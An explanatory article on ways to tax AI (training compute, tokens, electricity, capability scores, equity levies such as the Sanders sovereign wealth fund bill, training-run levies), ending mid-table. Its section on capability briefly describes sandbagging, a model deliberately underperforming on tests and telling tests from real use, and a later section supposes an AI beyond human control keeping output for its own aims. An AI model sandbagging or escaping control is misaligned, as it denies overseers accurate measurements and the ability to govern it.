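# Taxing AI by capability, compute, usage or displaced labor, and the incentives each tax creates

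## What a tax on AI can measure, and why the choice matters

The size of a tax on artificial intelligence depends on how much AI a company builds, runs, sells or uses, but "how much AI" has no natural unit. Governments, economists and AI companies have suggested measuring the arithmetic used to train a model, the electricity data centers draw, the text models process, the money customers pay, the workers employers replace, or the scores models earn on tests. A company that wants to pay less tax will reduce whichever of these the law counts. The choice matters because a cut in electricity use is usually welcome, but a tax based on test scores would give companies an unwelcome reason to test their models less.

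Few of these taxes are law yet. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) identifies a Virginia levy on data centers' electricity as apparently the first American tax of its kind. Most others exist only in bills, papers or campaign promises. Evidence about how AI companies would respond therefore comes mainly from economic theory and much older taxes.

### From electricity to answers

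Every AI product starts with specialized chips in a data center, which supplies their power and cooling. Some developers own their data centers, and others rent computing from a cloud provider. Developers use the chips to train a model. In pre-training, the first stage and the one that uses the most computing, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. This occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computing and more human labor. The result is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A developer can keep these private and sell access to the model, or publish them, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on machines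 the developer can't monitor.

Most customers pay for inference, which is running a trained model to produce answers or actions. Developers meter it in tokens, small units of text or other data, often a word or part of one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for one of the leading models, lists $8 per million tokens of input (what the customer sends) and $40 per million tokens of output.

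Training has its own unit, the floating-point operation or FLOP, which is a single step of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of these steps that went into a model, and researchers usually estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The six reflects roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies the rule to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens and gets 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. For a Qwen model of the same size with 36 trillion training tokens, it gets 1.7 × 10²⁴, more than double. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and for these the paper counts only the active ones, which lowers the total. A tax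 law would have to specify details such as whether to count all parameters or only the active ones.

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for how capable and risky a model is, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing tokens, acknowledges this precedent. But training compute has become a less accurate proxy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how, since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, when a model works through a problem at length before answering. A measure of training compute doesn't include the computing done at the time of use.

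Taxes on tokens and electricity would also cover different activities. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that AI used 53 to 76 terawatt-hours of electricity in the United States in 2024. It attributes 30 to 40 percent of AI's electricity to training, a share that is falling as inference grows. A tax on customers' tokens would not cover training, while a tax on data centers' electricity would cover it along with everything else the buildings run, from web search to video storage.

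Capability, meaning what a model can do and how well, cannot be metered directly, so evaluators test for it. Some combine many test results into a single score, called a capability index. Scores depend on elicitation, which is the effort, prompting, tools and computing power that testers use to find the most a model can do. A tester who allows one attempt and no tools will usually record a lower score than one who allows a hundred attempts and a code editor. Scores can also be too low because of sandbagging, which is deliberately scoring below true ability. Either the developer or the model itself may be responsible. Sandbagging by the model has become harder to dismiss, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

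### How taxes work

The tax base is what a government measures and taxes, and the rate is what it charges on that base. A per-unit tax is a fixed sum for each unit, while an ad valorem tax is a percentage of price or value. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would equal 6.25 percent of the input price but only 1.25 percent of the output price. Anthropic also charges 20 cents per million tokens for "cache reads", in which the system reuses text it has already processed, and the same tax would be two and a half times that price. An ad valorem tax of 3 percent would equal the same share of all three prices. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cost $10 for input and $50 for output. The price cut would have made the per-unit tax a quarter heavier relative to price and reduced revenue per token from the 3 percent tax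 by a fifth.

Whoever sends a tax payment to the government is often not the one who ends up poorer. Economists call the distribution of that loss the tax's incidence. Suppose a state taxes the electricity that data center operators use. The operators pay the bill, but they may raise the rent they charge AI developers, and the developers may in turn raise prices for their customers. The more easily customers can switch to an untaxed rival, the more of the tax the developer's shareholders will absorb instead of the customers. Faivre and Cen point out that a government may want higher prices if it aims to reduce a harmful activity. But if it aims to collect from the companies that gain most from AI, the tax fails when those companies pass it on through higher prices.

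The normal return is the minimum profit that makes an investment worth its risk, and rent is any profit above that. Suppose investors would put $1 billion into a project only if it earned them at least $100 million a year. If it earns $300 million a year, the rent is $200 million. A government can take half of that rent and leave the investors with $200 million, so they would still invest. But under a 50 percent tax on all profit, a similar project that earns $150 million would keep only $75 million, less than the $100 million investors require, and nobody would build it. Taxing rent is attractive for this reason, but it requires a tax office to know the normal return, which is hard in an industry where a few large successes have to pay for many failures.

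A corrective tax is instead meant to discourage harm. The English economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that when an activity harms people who have no part in it, a tax equal to the harm would make whoever is responsible take it into account. Factory smoke is the standard example. If each ton of smoke does $50 of damage to the neighbors, a tax of $50 per ton leads the factory's owner to prevent every ton that costs less than $50 to prevent. Setting the tax requires an estimate of the harm. Faivre and Cen observe that even for water this varies by place, since a gallon matters more where water is scarce, and they regard estimates of catastrophic risk from advanced AI as inherently speculative.

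### Revenue, deterrence and oversight

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute AI's costs and gains, and to pay for public oversight. For choosing a tax base, redistribution belongs with the older and broader purpose of raising revenue, because both require money and neither requires the taxed activity to shrink. The three purposes to distinguish are therefore raising revenue, discouraging harm and funding oversight.

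An AI tax meant to replace lost payroll taxes might have to raise far more than one meant to fund oversight. Governments that fear AI will replace workers are partly worried about losing payroll taxes. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects these taxes to bring the US government $1.8 trillion in 2026, against $404 billion from corporate taxes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates advanced models, received at least $55 million for AI research for fiscal 2026 and requested $73 million for the following year. A very low rate on almost any base could cover that, provided that the law reserved the money for oversight.

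Revenue and deterrence are harder to combine. Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, write that the two goals "pull in opposite directions". Revenue is the rate multiplied by the base, and the base shrinks as the rate rises, so revenue grows only as long as a 1 percent rise in the rate shrinks the base by less than 1 percent. If a tax of $1 a unit reduces an activity from 100 units to 95, the government collects $95 but deters little of the activity. If a tax of $10 a unit reduces it to 5 units, the government collects only $50 but nearly ends the activity.

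Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, find this conflict in the leading proposals. A tax on training compute discourages the training that makes models better, and its base shrinks as developers train more efficiently. A token tax falls on both productive and wasteful uses, and because businesses use AI to make other things, its cost spreads through the economy. The production efficiency theorem, a standard result in tax theory, is an argument against such taxes. A tax on windfall profits avoids the conflict because taxing a true windfall does not discourage the investment behind it, but such profits are hard to capture and substantial revenue may be years away.

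The argument is sound, but it is a weaker objection to a corrective tax than to one meant to raise revenue. If a tax equals the harm, the revenue comes from activity that is worthwhile even after counting the harm, and falling revenue means the harm is falling too. Falling revenue is a problem when a retraining program or a pension fund depends on the money.

### Britain's window tax

The best-documented case of a tax changing what it measured is the English window tax, which King William III introduced in 1696. Parliament wanted to tax wealth, and the number of windows in a house seemed a fair index of it. Anyone could also count windows from the street, whereas the earlier hearth tax had required collectors to go inside and count fireplaces, which people resented. Adam Smith later objected that a country house renting for £10 might have more windows than a London house renting for £500.

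Oates and Schwab (2015), in *The Window Tax*, used local tax records to study how owners responded to the tax. Between 1747 and 1757, a house with nine windows or fewer was untaxed. The tax was 6 pence on every window in a house with 10 to 14, 9 pence on every window in a house with 15 to 19, and a shilling (12 pence) on every window in a house with 20 or more. Adding a tenth window therefore raised the bill from nothing to 5 shillings, at a time when average income was a little under £20 a year. A threshold at which the whole bill jumps like this is called a notch. If the tax had applied only to windows beyond the ninth, the tenth would have cost 6 pence.

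If owners had ignored the tax, the number of houses should have changed only gradually from one window count to the next. Among 496 homes, most of them in the market town of Ludlow, it did not:

| Threshold | Homes two windows below it | Homes one window below it | Homes exactly at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 windows | 4.2% | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| 15 windows | 6.0% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 20 windows | 3.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% |

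A second test came in 1761, when Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows. In a sample of 170 houses from the next few years, 27.4 percent had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0 percent in the earlier sample. The later houses were in different counties, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tax. But only 5.1 percent of the later houses had six windows and 2.9 percent had eight, so the tax is probably the reason so many had seven.

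A tax's excess burden is what taxpayers lose beyond what the government receives. A family that bricked up its tenth window paid no tax and lived in a darker house, so its entire loss was excess burden. In a simulation that Oates and Schwab fitted to the Ludlow data, the excess burden was 13.4 percent of revenue overall, and 62 percent of the tax paid among households just below a threshold. These figures are rough because the simulation depends on an estimate of how strongly demand for windows responds to price, and Oates and Schwab had nothing to check it against. Doctors blamed the lack of ventilation for typhus and other diseases, but Parliament kept the tax until 1851.

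People disputed even what counted as a window. In 1848 a Cambridge professor paid window tax on a hole in his coal cellar wall. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, raised a similar problem about AI when he asked Bloomberg Government how anyone would identify one token "in a digital world" where things can be endlessly divided and rearranged.

### Disclosure, elicitation and safety spending

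Owners could reduce their window tax by bricking up a window for good, or by covering it until the assessor had gone and then reopening it. Temporary covering was common enough that in 1747 Parliament set a fine of 20 shillings for each window that an owner reopened without notice. An AI developer could likewise reduce its tax by building a smaller or weaker model, or by making the same model look smaller or weaker. How easily it can disguise the model depends on who holds the measurements. A utility meters a data center's electricity, but the developer usually has the best figures for training compute and capability, and sometimes the only ones.

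Any assessment of an AI tax should consider how the tax affects disclosure. Outsiders need a model's parameter count and the size of its training data to apply the 6 × N × D rule, and a tax on training compute would give a developer a reason to keep both secret.

If a higher score means a higher tax, thorough elicitation can also raise a developer's tax bill, on top of the cost of running the tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on AI measurement, argues that once scores affect regulation or market access, companies have an incentive to steer the design of tests toward their own strengths, and that this incentive grows with the stakes. This is a prediction from a theoretical model, and no government has yet tied a tax to a score. Other tax bases can affect elicitation too. For example, a token tax that covered a developer's own testing would be higher for a hundred attempts than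 for one.

Safety spending depends heavily on tax details that look like bookkeeping. Under a 25 percent tax on profit, a company that spends $100 more on safety research reports $100 less profit and pays $25 less tax. Under a tax on sales, the same spending doesn't reduce its tax. If a company runs a second model to monitor the first for dangerous behavior, a per-token tax that covered both would make the monitoring more expensive.

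## What tax theory recommends, and the proposal to take company shares

Economists have long studied which taxes do the least damage for each dollar they raise. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply that research to an economy in which machines can do almost all the work people are now paid for. They treat taxes only as a source of revenue, and in a footnote they set aside taxes meant to steer what companies invent or to charge developers for harm, including the risk of human extinction. They advise against a tax on computing power because it is an inefficient way to raise money, so a regulator worried about dangerous training runs could agree with them and still want the tax.

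### Why inputs should go untaxed

Their advice relies on the production efficiency theorem, which Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. According to the theorem, a government that needs revenue should tax what people consume, not what businesses buy to make other things.

Suppose an accounting firm can prepare a household's tax return with either $60 of AI tokens or $65 of clerks' time. It chooses the tokens. A 10 percent tax on tokens raises their cost to $66, so the firm switches to clerks. Each return now costs $5 more to prepare, and the government collects nothing. A $5 tax on the finished return would have raised the customer's price by the same $5, but the firm would have kept using tokens and the government would have collected $5. Under the theorem, the lost $5 is waste. Someone who wants to protect the clerks may disagree, and Korinek has argued elsewhere, with Joseph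 Stiglitz, that protecting workers can justify some waste when supporting them directly is expensive.

Taxes on inputs also accumulate along a supply chain. Suppose a cloud company sells $40 of computing to a model developer, which sells $70 of tokens to an app company, which sells a $100 service to a household. A 3 percent tax on every sale would raise $6.30 on total sales of $210. If one company did all three jobs, the tax would raise only $3, so it gives the companies a reason to merge. A value-added tax (VAT) avoids this by crediting businesses for the tax on their purchases, so the tax ultimately falls only on the household's $100 purchase.

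Korinek and Lockwood divide AI taxes into those on capital, meaning the equipment that produces things, and those on consumption. Their recommendations depend on how far AI has changed the economy. In the first stage they describe, human labor loses most of its value, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of output for purposes of their own.

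| Tax | What it falls on | Korinek and Lockwood's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Capital | Mainly for the second stage; exempt AI development |
| Robot tax | Capital | Mainly for the second stage; tax only robots that AI systems own |
| Token tax on final use | Consumption | Suits the first stage, through a VAT that exempts businesses |
| Tax on robot services to consumers | Consumption | Suits the first stage, at the point of service |
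| Tax on digital services to consumers | Consumption | Suits the first stage, through existing VATs |

Tokens are consumption when a household asks a chatbot a question and an input when the accounting firm uses them, so a token tax that doesn't exempt businesses would partly be a tax on inputs, which the theorem rules out. Electricity isn't in their list, but a data center's power is also an input, so the same reasoning applies.

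### When wages shrink

As AI does more of the work, wages make up less of the economy, and so does anything a government can collect from them. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is:

maximum revenue = L / (1 + εL)

L is labor's share of output, and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. The figures here assume an ε of 0.5, purely as an illustration. If workers earn two-thirds of output, roughly today's level, wage taxes can raise at most half of output. If they earn a tenth, the maximum is 9.5 percent. Total US taxes are about 25 percent of output. With this ε, wage taxes alone could no longer raise that much once labor's share fell below about 29 percent. Wage tax revenue in dollars could still rise if AI made the economy much larger.

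Korinek and Lockwood would shift the tax burden to consumption. They calculate that a consumption tax replacing every current US tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent. People who live on AI shares would pay it as well as people who live on wages, because both groups spend money.

Korinek and Lockwood prefer a consumption tax to a tax on the return on savings because a tax on returns compounds. Suppose savings earn 5 percent a year and the government takes 40 percent of that, leaving 3 percent. Someone who spends the money after one year has about 2 percent less than without the tax, but someone who waits 30 years has 44 percent less. This strongly discourages saving, which means fewer data centers and factories get built. A consumption tax at a constant rate takes the same share whenever the money is spent. Evasion and the cost of collection limit consumption taxes, however, and where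 a government has reached those limits, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on capital as second best.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, are less hopeful about token taxes. Once AI can do every essential task, they expect physical equipment such as chips and robots to become the scarce input. Owners of that equipment would collect nearly all income, while the share going to AI software, and with it the revenue from taxing AI services, would shrink toward zero. They favor taxing capital or spreading its ownership. Their model is designed to track inequality and doesn't specify how people decide to save, so it can't be used to estimate the harm that worries Korinek and Lockwood.

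Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School agrees that consumption taxes will probably grow, but doubts that this would be a major change. In Weinzierl (2025), *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, which responds to an earlier draft of their paper, he points out that most rich countries already have VATs, and that if AI makes a country far richer, fairly low rates will fund its government. He thinks the harder problem is what happens to people who lose their careers. Korinek and Lockwood's model supports them with an equal payment to everyone. Weinzierl suspects that this would be of limited help to a society where most people don't work, and suggests large subsidies for work instead, including for meaningful tasks that are unpaid today.

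### When AI systems keep what they produce

In the second stage a consumption tax fails too, because much of what AI produces never reaches a human consumer. Korinek and Lockwood imagine one AI system that owns all the capital in the economy. Each year it uses part of its output for its own aims and keeps the rest. The government can't tax the part it uses, but takes a fixed fraction of what the system keeps, and people live on that. Taking a larger fraction gives people more to consume this year but leaves less capital to grow.

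Let K be the capital at the start of a year, G the factor by which it grows after the AI's own spending, and t the tax rate. Then:

human consumption this year = t × G × K

capital next year = (1 − t) × G × K

After s years the original capital, K₀, has been multiplied by (1 − t) × G a total of s times, so people consume t × G × K₀ × [(1 − t) × G]ˢ. The model measures how much people value consumption by its logarithm, which means that a 1 percent increase is worth the same to a rich society as to a poor one. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

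ln t + s × ln(1 − t) + terms that do not contain t

People also care less about the future than the present. The discount factor, β, is the weight they give to next year relative to this year, so the year after next counts for β² and so on. Adding up every year with these weights gives:

ln t / (1 − β) + β × ln(1 − t) / (1 − β)²

The first term is the benefit of a higher tax now, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The best rate is the one at which a small increase adds as much to the first as it takes from the second:

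1 / [(1 − β) × t] = β / [(1 − β)² × (1 − t)]

Multiplying out gives (1 − β) × (1 − t) = β × t, so t = 1 − β, and the rate depends on how patient people are. Economists often put β at about 0.96, which gives a rate of about 4 percent. The AI's productivity and goals don't affect the rate, because G appears only in the terms without t.

The 4 percent tax applies to the whole stock of capital, so it takes more than 4 percent of the year's income. If G is 1.2, capital of $100 grows to $120 and the tax takes $4.80, which is 24 percent of the $20 gain.

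The result is also sensitive to the logarithm. Korinek and Lockwood give a variant in which people are less willing to trade consumption now for consumption later:

t = 1 − β^σ × G^(σ − 1)

σ measures that willingness, and setting it to 1 gives the first formula. With σ at 0.5, which they consider more realistic, and the same β and G, the rate rises to about 11 percent, because people who expect to be much richer later would rather take more now. On the $100 of capital, the tax would take $12.70, or 63 percent of the year's gain. Changing one assumption about people's preferences nearly triples the rate, so neither figure is ready to be written into law.

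The other assumptions are stronger. The AI is assumed to spend the same fraction of its output whatever the tax, and never to hide capital or move it abroad. Its own welfare is given no weight. The most important assumption is that the government can make it pay. Weinzierl asks why an AI so far beyond human control would "allow" anyone to tax it, and neither formula addresses that question. If people are still in charge, he is less worried about taxing capital than Korinek and Lockwood are. Output would be so abundant that some lost investment would hardly matter, and taxing the owners could help the public accept the economic system as legitimate. He believes that benefit could be far larger than the lost efficiency.

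### Rents and public ownership

In both stages, Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents heavily, in principle at close to 100 percent. They expect AI to create rents through market power and through resources nobody can reproduce, such as certain datasets or rare earth deposits.

Rents are hard to recognize. Imagine that ten AI companies each invest $1 billion. Nine fail, and the tenth becomes worth $12 billion. Together, the ten turned $10 billion into $12 billion, an ordinary return for a very risky bet, even though the winner's $11 billion gain looks like a windfall on its own. If investors had expected a 90 percent tax on that gain, they would have counted on getting back only $2.1 billion of their $10 billion, and none of the ten companies would have existed.

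A cash-flow tax can solve this in theory. It lets a company deduct the whole cost of an investment at once, allows no deduction for interest, and treats losses the same way as gains. At a rate of 50 percent, a company that invests $100 million gets $50 million back from the government. If the project later brings in $130 million, the company pays $65 million in tax and keeps $65 million. That is a 30 percent return on the $50 million it put in, the same return it would have earned without the tax. The government in effect pays half the costs and takes half the proceeds. But it would also have to pay half the costs of the nine failures, and Korinek and Lockwood note that governments find it hard to treat losses and gains alike.

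Public ownership of shares can work in a similar way. Korinek and Lockwood describe governments using tax revenue to buy stakes in AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. A fund that pays the market price takes nothing from investors, so it doesn't deter them, but it also doesn't capture profits that the share price already reflects. It does provide insurance, since the shares would gain most in a future where AI does extremely well and revenue from wage taxes collapses.

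Two private arrangements have similar aims. Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to share exceptional profits. This doesn't affect ordinary projects, but it reduces what the company keeps from the rare large successes that pay for failures. It also applies only to companies that volunteer. Universal basic capital would give everyone a holding in AI companies. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell these holdings, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. They also suspect, but have not tested, that taxing capital gives its owners more reason to hide assets, move them abroad or lobby than spreading ownership does.

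These methods distort investment little because the government either pays for its share or takes only profit beyond what investors need to make investing worthwhile. Under the most ambitious American proposal for public ownership, the government would take company shares without paying for them and without limiting its take to that excess profit.

### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

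On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which would give the federal government half of every large AI company. Columbia Gorge News found no cosponsors that month, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) rated the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though the general idea has wider support. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the end of the current Congress in early January 2027. President Trump ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025. In June 2026 he said his administration would "look into" stakes in AI companies, but no federal fund existed then.

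The U.S. Senate bill calls the levy an excise tax, but companies would pay it in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. The company's resources would not change, so each old share would represent half as much of them. Nobody would need to value the company, which avoids a dispute common to most wealth taxes, and its owners would gain nothing by making it look less valuable. Sen. Bernie Sanders's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates the fund's starting value at $7 trillion and proposes to pay out 5 percent a year, or a little over $1,000 per American. It also says that if the companies lose value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government." That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, because the fund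 would still lose half of whatever the companies lost.

The levy applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI businesses, counting related companies as one. This threshold creates a notch, like the tenth window under England's window tax, but much larger. A startup worth $4 billion with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing. With $201 million, its owners would give up $2 billion of their stake. A company close to the threshold would have a good reason to delay a launch or turn customers away for a while, though few promising companies would stay small forever to avoid the levy.

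Four kinds of business count under the proposal: AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure, advanced robotics and "AI services". Only AI services are defined by a test of the model. The category covers developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust each year as training methods improve. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters was trained with 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about one-fourteenth of the threshold. Training only smaller models wouldn't exempt a developer that also ran large AI data centers.

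Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* notes that the four categories would cover Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX. Such companies would have 90 days to separate their AI operations from the rest of their business, and Axios doubts that anyone could identify the boundary. It also asks whether the levy would take from the people it is meant to help, since pension funds own many of the shares it would dilute.

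### Whether investors would believe it was a one-time tax

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, which is its best economic defense for companies that already exist. Their investors have already spent the money, so taking half the result can't change their decision to invest. Korinek and Lockwood agree that a surprise tax on existing capital distorts less than a continuing tax on its returns. But they reject it as a practical policy because owners would regard it as expropriation and a government that had done it once would have the same reason to do it again.

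Investors would require higher returns if they thought there was even a small chance that the government would take shares again. If they saw a one-in-ten chance each year of losing half of their remaining capital this way, they would expect to lose 5 percent of it a year. An investment that once needed to earn 10 percent a year would then need to earn about 15 percent.

Much of the harm doesn't depend on what investors fear, because the bill itself makes the levy recur. According to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, new companies would pay when their AI sales reached $200 million. Anyone founding an AI company would therefore know from the start that they would have to give up half of it if it succeeded. For future companies this is equivalent to a 50 percent tax on all profit, including the normal return, so some projects worth building without the levy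 would never start.

Companies that had already paid the levy would face it again whenever they issued shares, because the fund would receive one free share for every share that went to anyone else. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion after the first levy, with private owners and the fund holding $5 billion each, and it raises $1 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $11 billion, and the fund owns half of that, or $5.5 billion. The new investors' shares are worth the $1 billion they paid, which leaves the original private owners with $4.5 billion, $500 million less than before. They would break even only if the $1 billion raised added $2 billion to the company's value.

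Borrowing and reinvesting profits wouldn't trigger the rule, so companies would rely on those instead. That is easier for Microsoft than for a startup with no profits and little to offer a lender. The rule also covers shares that companies give to employees. Paying someone $100 in cash would cost the private owners $50, since the fund owns half the company and bears half the expense, but paying $100 in shares would cost them the full $100, because the fund would receive matching shares. Young companies that are short of cash often pay in shares, so they would find it harder to compete for researchers.

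An amendment could remove most of this distortion by making the fund pay what other buyers pay for its half of each new issue. But then the fund would need money, and free shares are the bill's main attraction. The bill's supporters can also answer that efficiency isn't the only test. Its findings describe AI as a public resource built from humanity's books, art and conversations, and Weinzierl's point about legitimacy gives that argument some support from within economics. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, rejects the comparison with the oil funds of Norway and Alaska. He objects that those governments already owned or controlled the resources that pay for their funds, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

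### What half-public ownership would do to safety

A half share of the profits wouldn't by itself change how much a company spends on safety. The fund would bear half the cost of a $100 safety test and receive half of any benefit, so the ratio of benefit to cost would stay the same for the private owners. The fund could change safety spending only through its votes.

The president would nominate, and the Senate confirm, seven commissioners to cast those votes. The bill gives them five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They would put as many directors on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed, and those directors could favor safety over profit without fear of a lawsuit from other shareholders. With half the votes, the commissioners could block any decision that needs a majority, and they could often win votes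 too, because some private shareholders never vote. A commission that cared about safety could insist on more testing, or hold back a model that had failed its tests, without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

The commission would be less able to stop a race between companies, because the bill forbids it to use its votes in ways that coordinate how competitors behave. Requiring every leading developer to delay the same kind of model might well break that rule, even though an owner of half of each company would gain little from a race among them.

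The fund would also have a strong incentive to seek high profits. Paying out 5 percent of its $7 trillion would take $350 billion a year. The bill specifies that no payout shall require the fund to sell shares, but Axios notes that it doesn't explain where else the cash would come from. If it came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, since private shareholders would receive as much as the fund, and they couldn't spend that money on research. Regulators would face a similar conflict. If a safety rule reduced the companies' value by 10 percent, the fund would lose $700 billion and each American's annual payment would fall by about $100. DeHaven argues that a government can't neutrally regulate companies it partly owns.

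The levy avoids the main danger of a tax on capability, which is that it gives developers a reason to test less or hide the results. A leading developer would owe half its shares whether its model scored well or badly. Only a company near the training threshold would gain by understating its figures. Government directors could also see internal test results that outsiders can't, but the public might learn much less. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and describe its positions on company boards every year, but the annual report could leave out any "material nonpublic information", and an alarming test result could easily qualify. Publishing such a result could also lower the value of the fund.

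Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a much smaller stake, giving a US fund 5 percent of the leading AI companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). This would take far less from investors, but a fund with 5 percent of the votes could rarely block a company's decisions, and the government would still profit when AI shares rose. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want such a fund partly as insurance against regulation.

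## A levy on large training runs

A government that wants to slow the most advanced AI, and cares less about revenue, could tax training itself. A team at a hackathon, a short contest for producing policy ideas, worked out one way to do it. They started from training data, because the most general models learn from enormous amounts of it. But a flat fee per byte would also fall on harmless work, such as finding the most common English words on the internet. Their tax therefore multiplies the amount of data by the size of the model:

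charge at any point in training = γ × P × D − exemption (or zero, if that is negative)

tax on a training run = charge at the end − charge at the start

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of bytes the model has been trained on so far. The price, γ (gamma), varies with the type of data, since a picture takes up far more bytes than a sentence. The exemption frees small models from the tax.

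The team set the price, γ, so that ChatGPT would owe $1 billion, about 200 times their estimate of its training cost. They assumed it had 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text. With no exemption, γ is then $1 billion ÷ (175 billion × 45 trillion), or about $1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶. At that price, a skin cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would owe 73 cents. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would owe about $61 million, assuming four bytes per token. Developers discard much of the text they collect, so the bill also depends on whether the tax counts data before or after filtering. If filtering cut ChatGPT's 45 terabytes to one and the tax counted only what remained, its bill would be $22 million.

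The subtraction in the second line stops developers from splitting a run to use the exemption twice. Suppose the exemption is $100 million and a model's full data would bring γ × P × D to $1 billion. The tax on one long run is $900 million. If the developer splits the run in half, it pays $400 million for the first half and $900 million − $400 million, or $500 million, for the second, so the total is the same. If the halves were taxed as unrelated runs, the developer would save $100 million. The rule works only if every model has a record of its earlier training, so the team would require data centers to keep logs from their chips.

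A tax on parameters times data is nearly a tax on training compute, which the 6 × N × D rule estimates from the same two quantities. The two taxes differ when a developer trains on the same data repeatedly. Ten passes through a dataset take ten times the compute of one pass, but the tax formula counts the data once.

### Charging by distance from the frontier

A charge proportional to size suits car exhaust, since a thousand drivers do about a thousand times the harm of one. One reader of the proposal replied that AI is different because the first company to train a new generation of models creates a large risk by advancing the frontier, while a company that trains a similar model later adds less. The reader suggested taxing only models above some fraction of the size of the largest yet trained, perhaps 30 percent, in proportion to how far they exceed that threshold.

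Suppose the levy is $100 million for every 10²⁵ FLOP above 30 percent of the largest run so far, which used 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that then trains at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP pays $2.7 billion. A rival that trains at 10²⁶ FLOP before that run pays $700 million, but if it waits until the larger run has raised the threshold to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it pays $100 million. The levy therefore rewards waiting, which is what someone worried about an AI race would want.

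The tax office would have to know where the frontier is, however, and developers don't release every model they train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 about figures Anthropic published in December, reports that the company had trained three unreleased models since August and that the latest scored well above its best public model. Anthropic published these figures voluntarily, and a tax office couldn't rely on every developer to do the same.

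A tax threshold that moves with the frontier makes sense if the danger is that someone will lose control of a system more capable than any before it. It makes less sense if the danger is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the tenth company to sell such a model still adds danger. The reader doubted that a tax was the right tool in any case, since a rich enough company could pay it and continue the run. Fewer than five companies at a time might have a realistic chance of winning the race, so a government could simply require them to get a permit, and could stop a run by refusing one.

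### Why laws use training compute

Lawmakers already use training compute to decide which models to regulate, though not yet to tax them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, note that the EU's AI Act counts models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP among those that pose systemic risk, and that the American AI Diffusion Framework set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. 机器之心 reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10²⁶.

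A levy on large training runs is attractive because larger runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track, and because the size of a run roughly predicts what the model will be able to do (Caputo 2025). Developers choose the number of parameters and the amount of data before training starts, so they can estimate the tax in advance. Nobody knows a model's test scores until it exists, and two competent testers can disagree about them, but they should get the same count of operations if they follow the same rules.

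A training run of 10²⁶ operations is hard to hide. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour (round figures chosen for illustration), the run would take about 29,000 chips 100 days and cost roughly $140 million. It would leave rental invoices and electricity bills that an auditor could check.

### Two ways to tax a run above the line

A tax threshold can work as a notch, where a run that crosses it owes tax on all its compute, or as an exemption, where the run owes tax only on the compute above the threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and the rate is $20 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, a run just over the threshold owes about $200 million under a notch and almost nothing under an exemption.

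| Training compute | Tax on the whole run | Tax only above the line |
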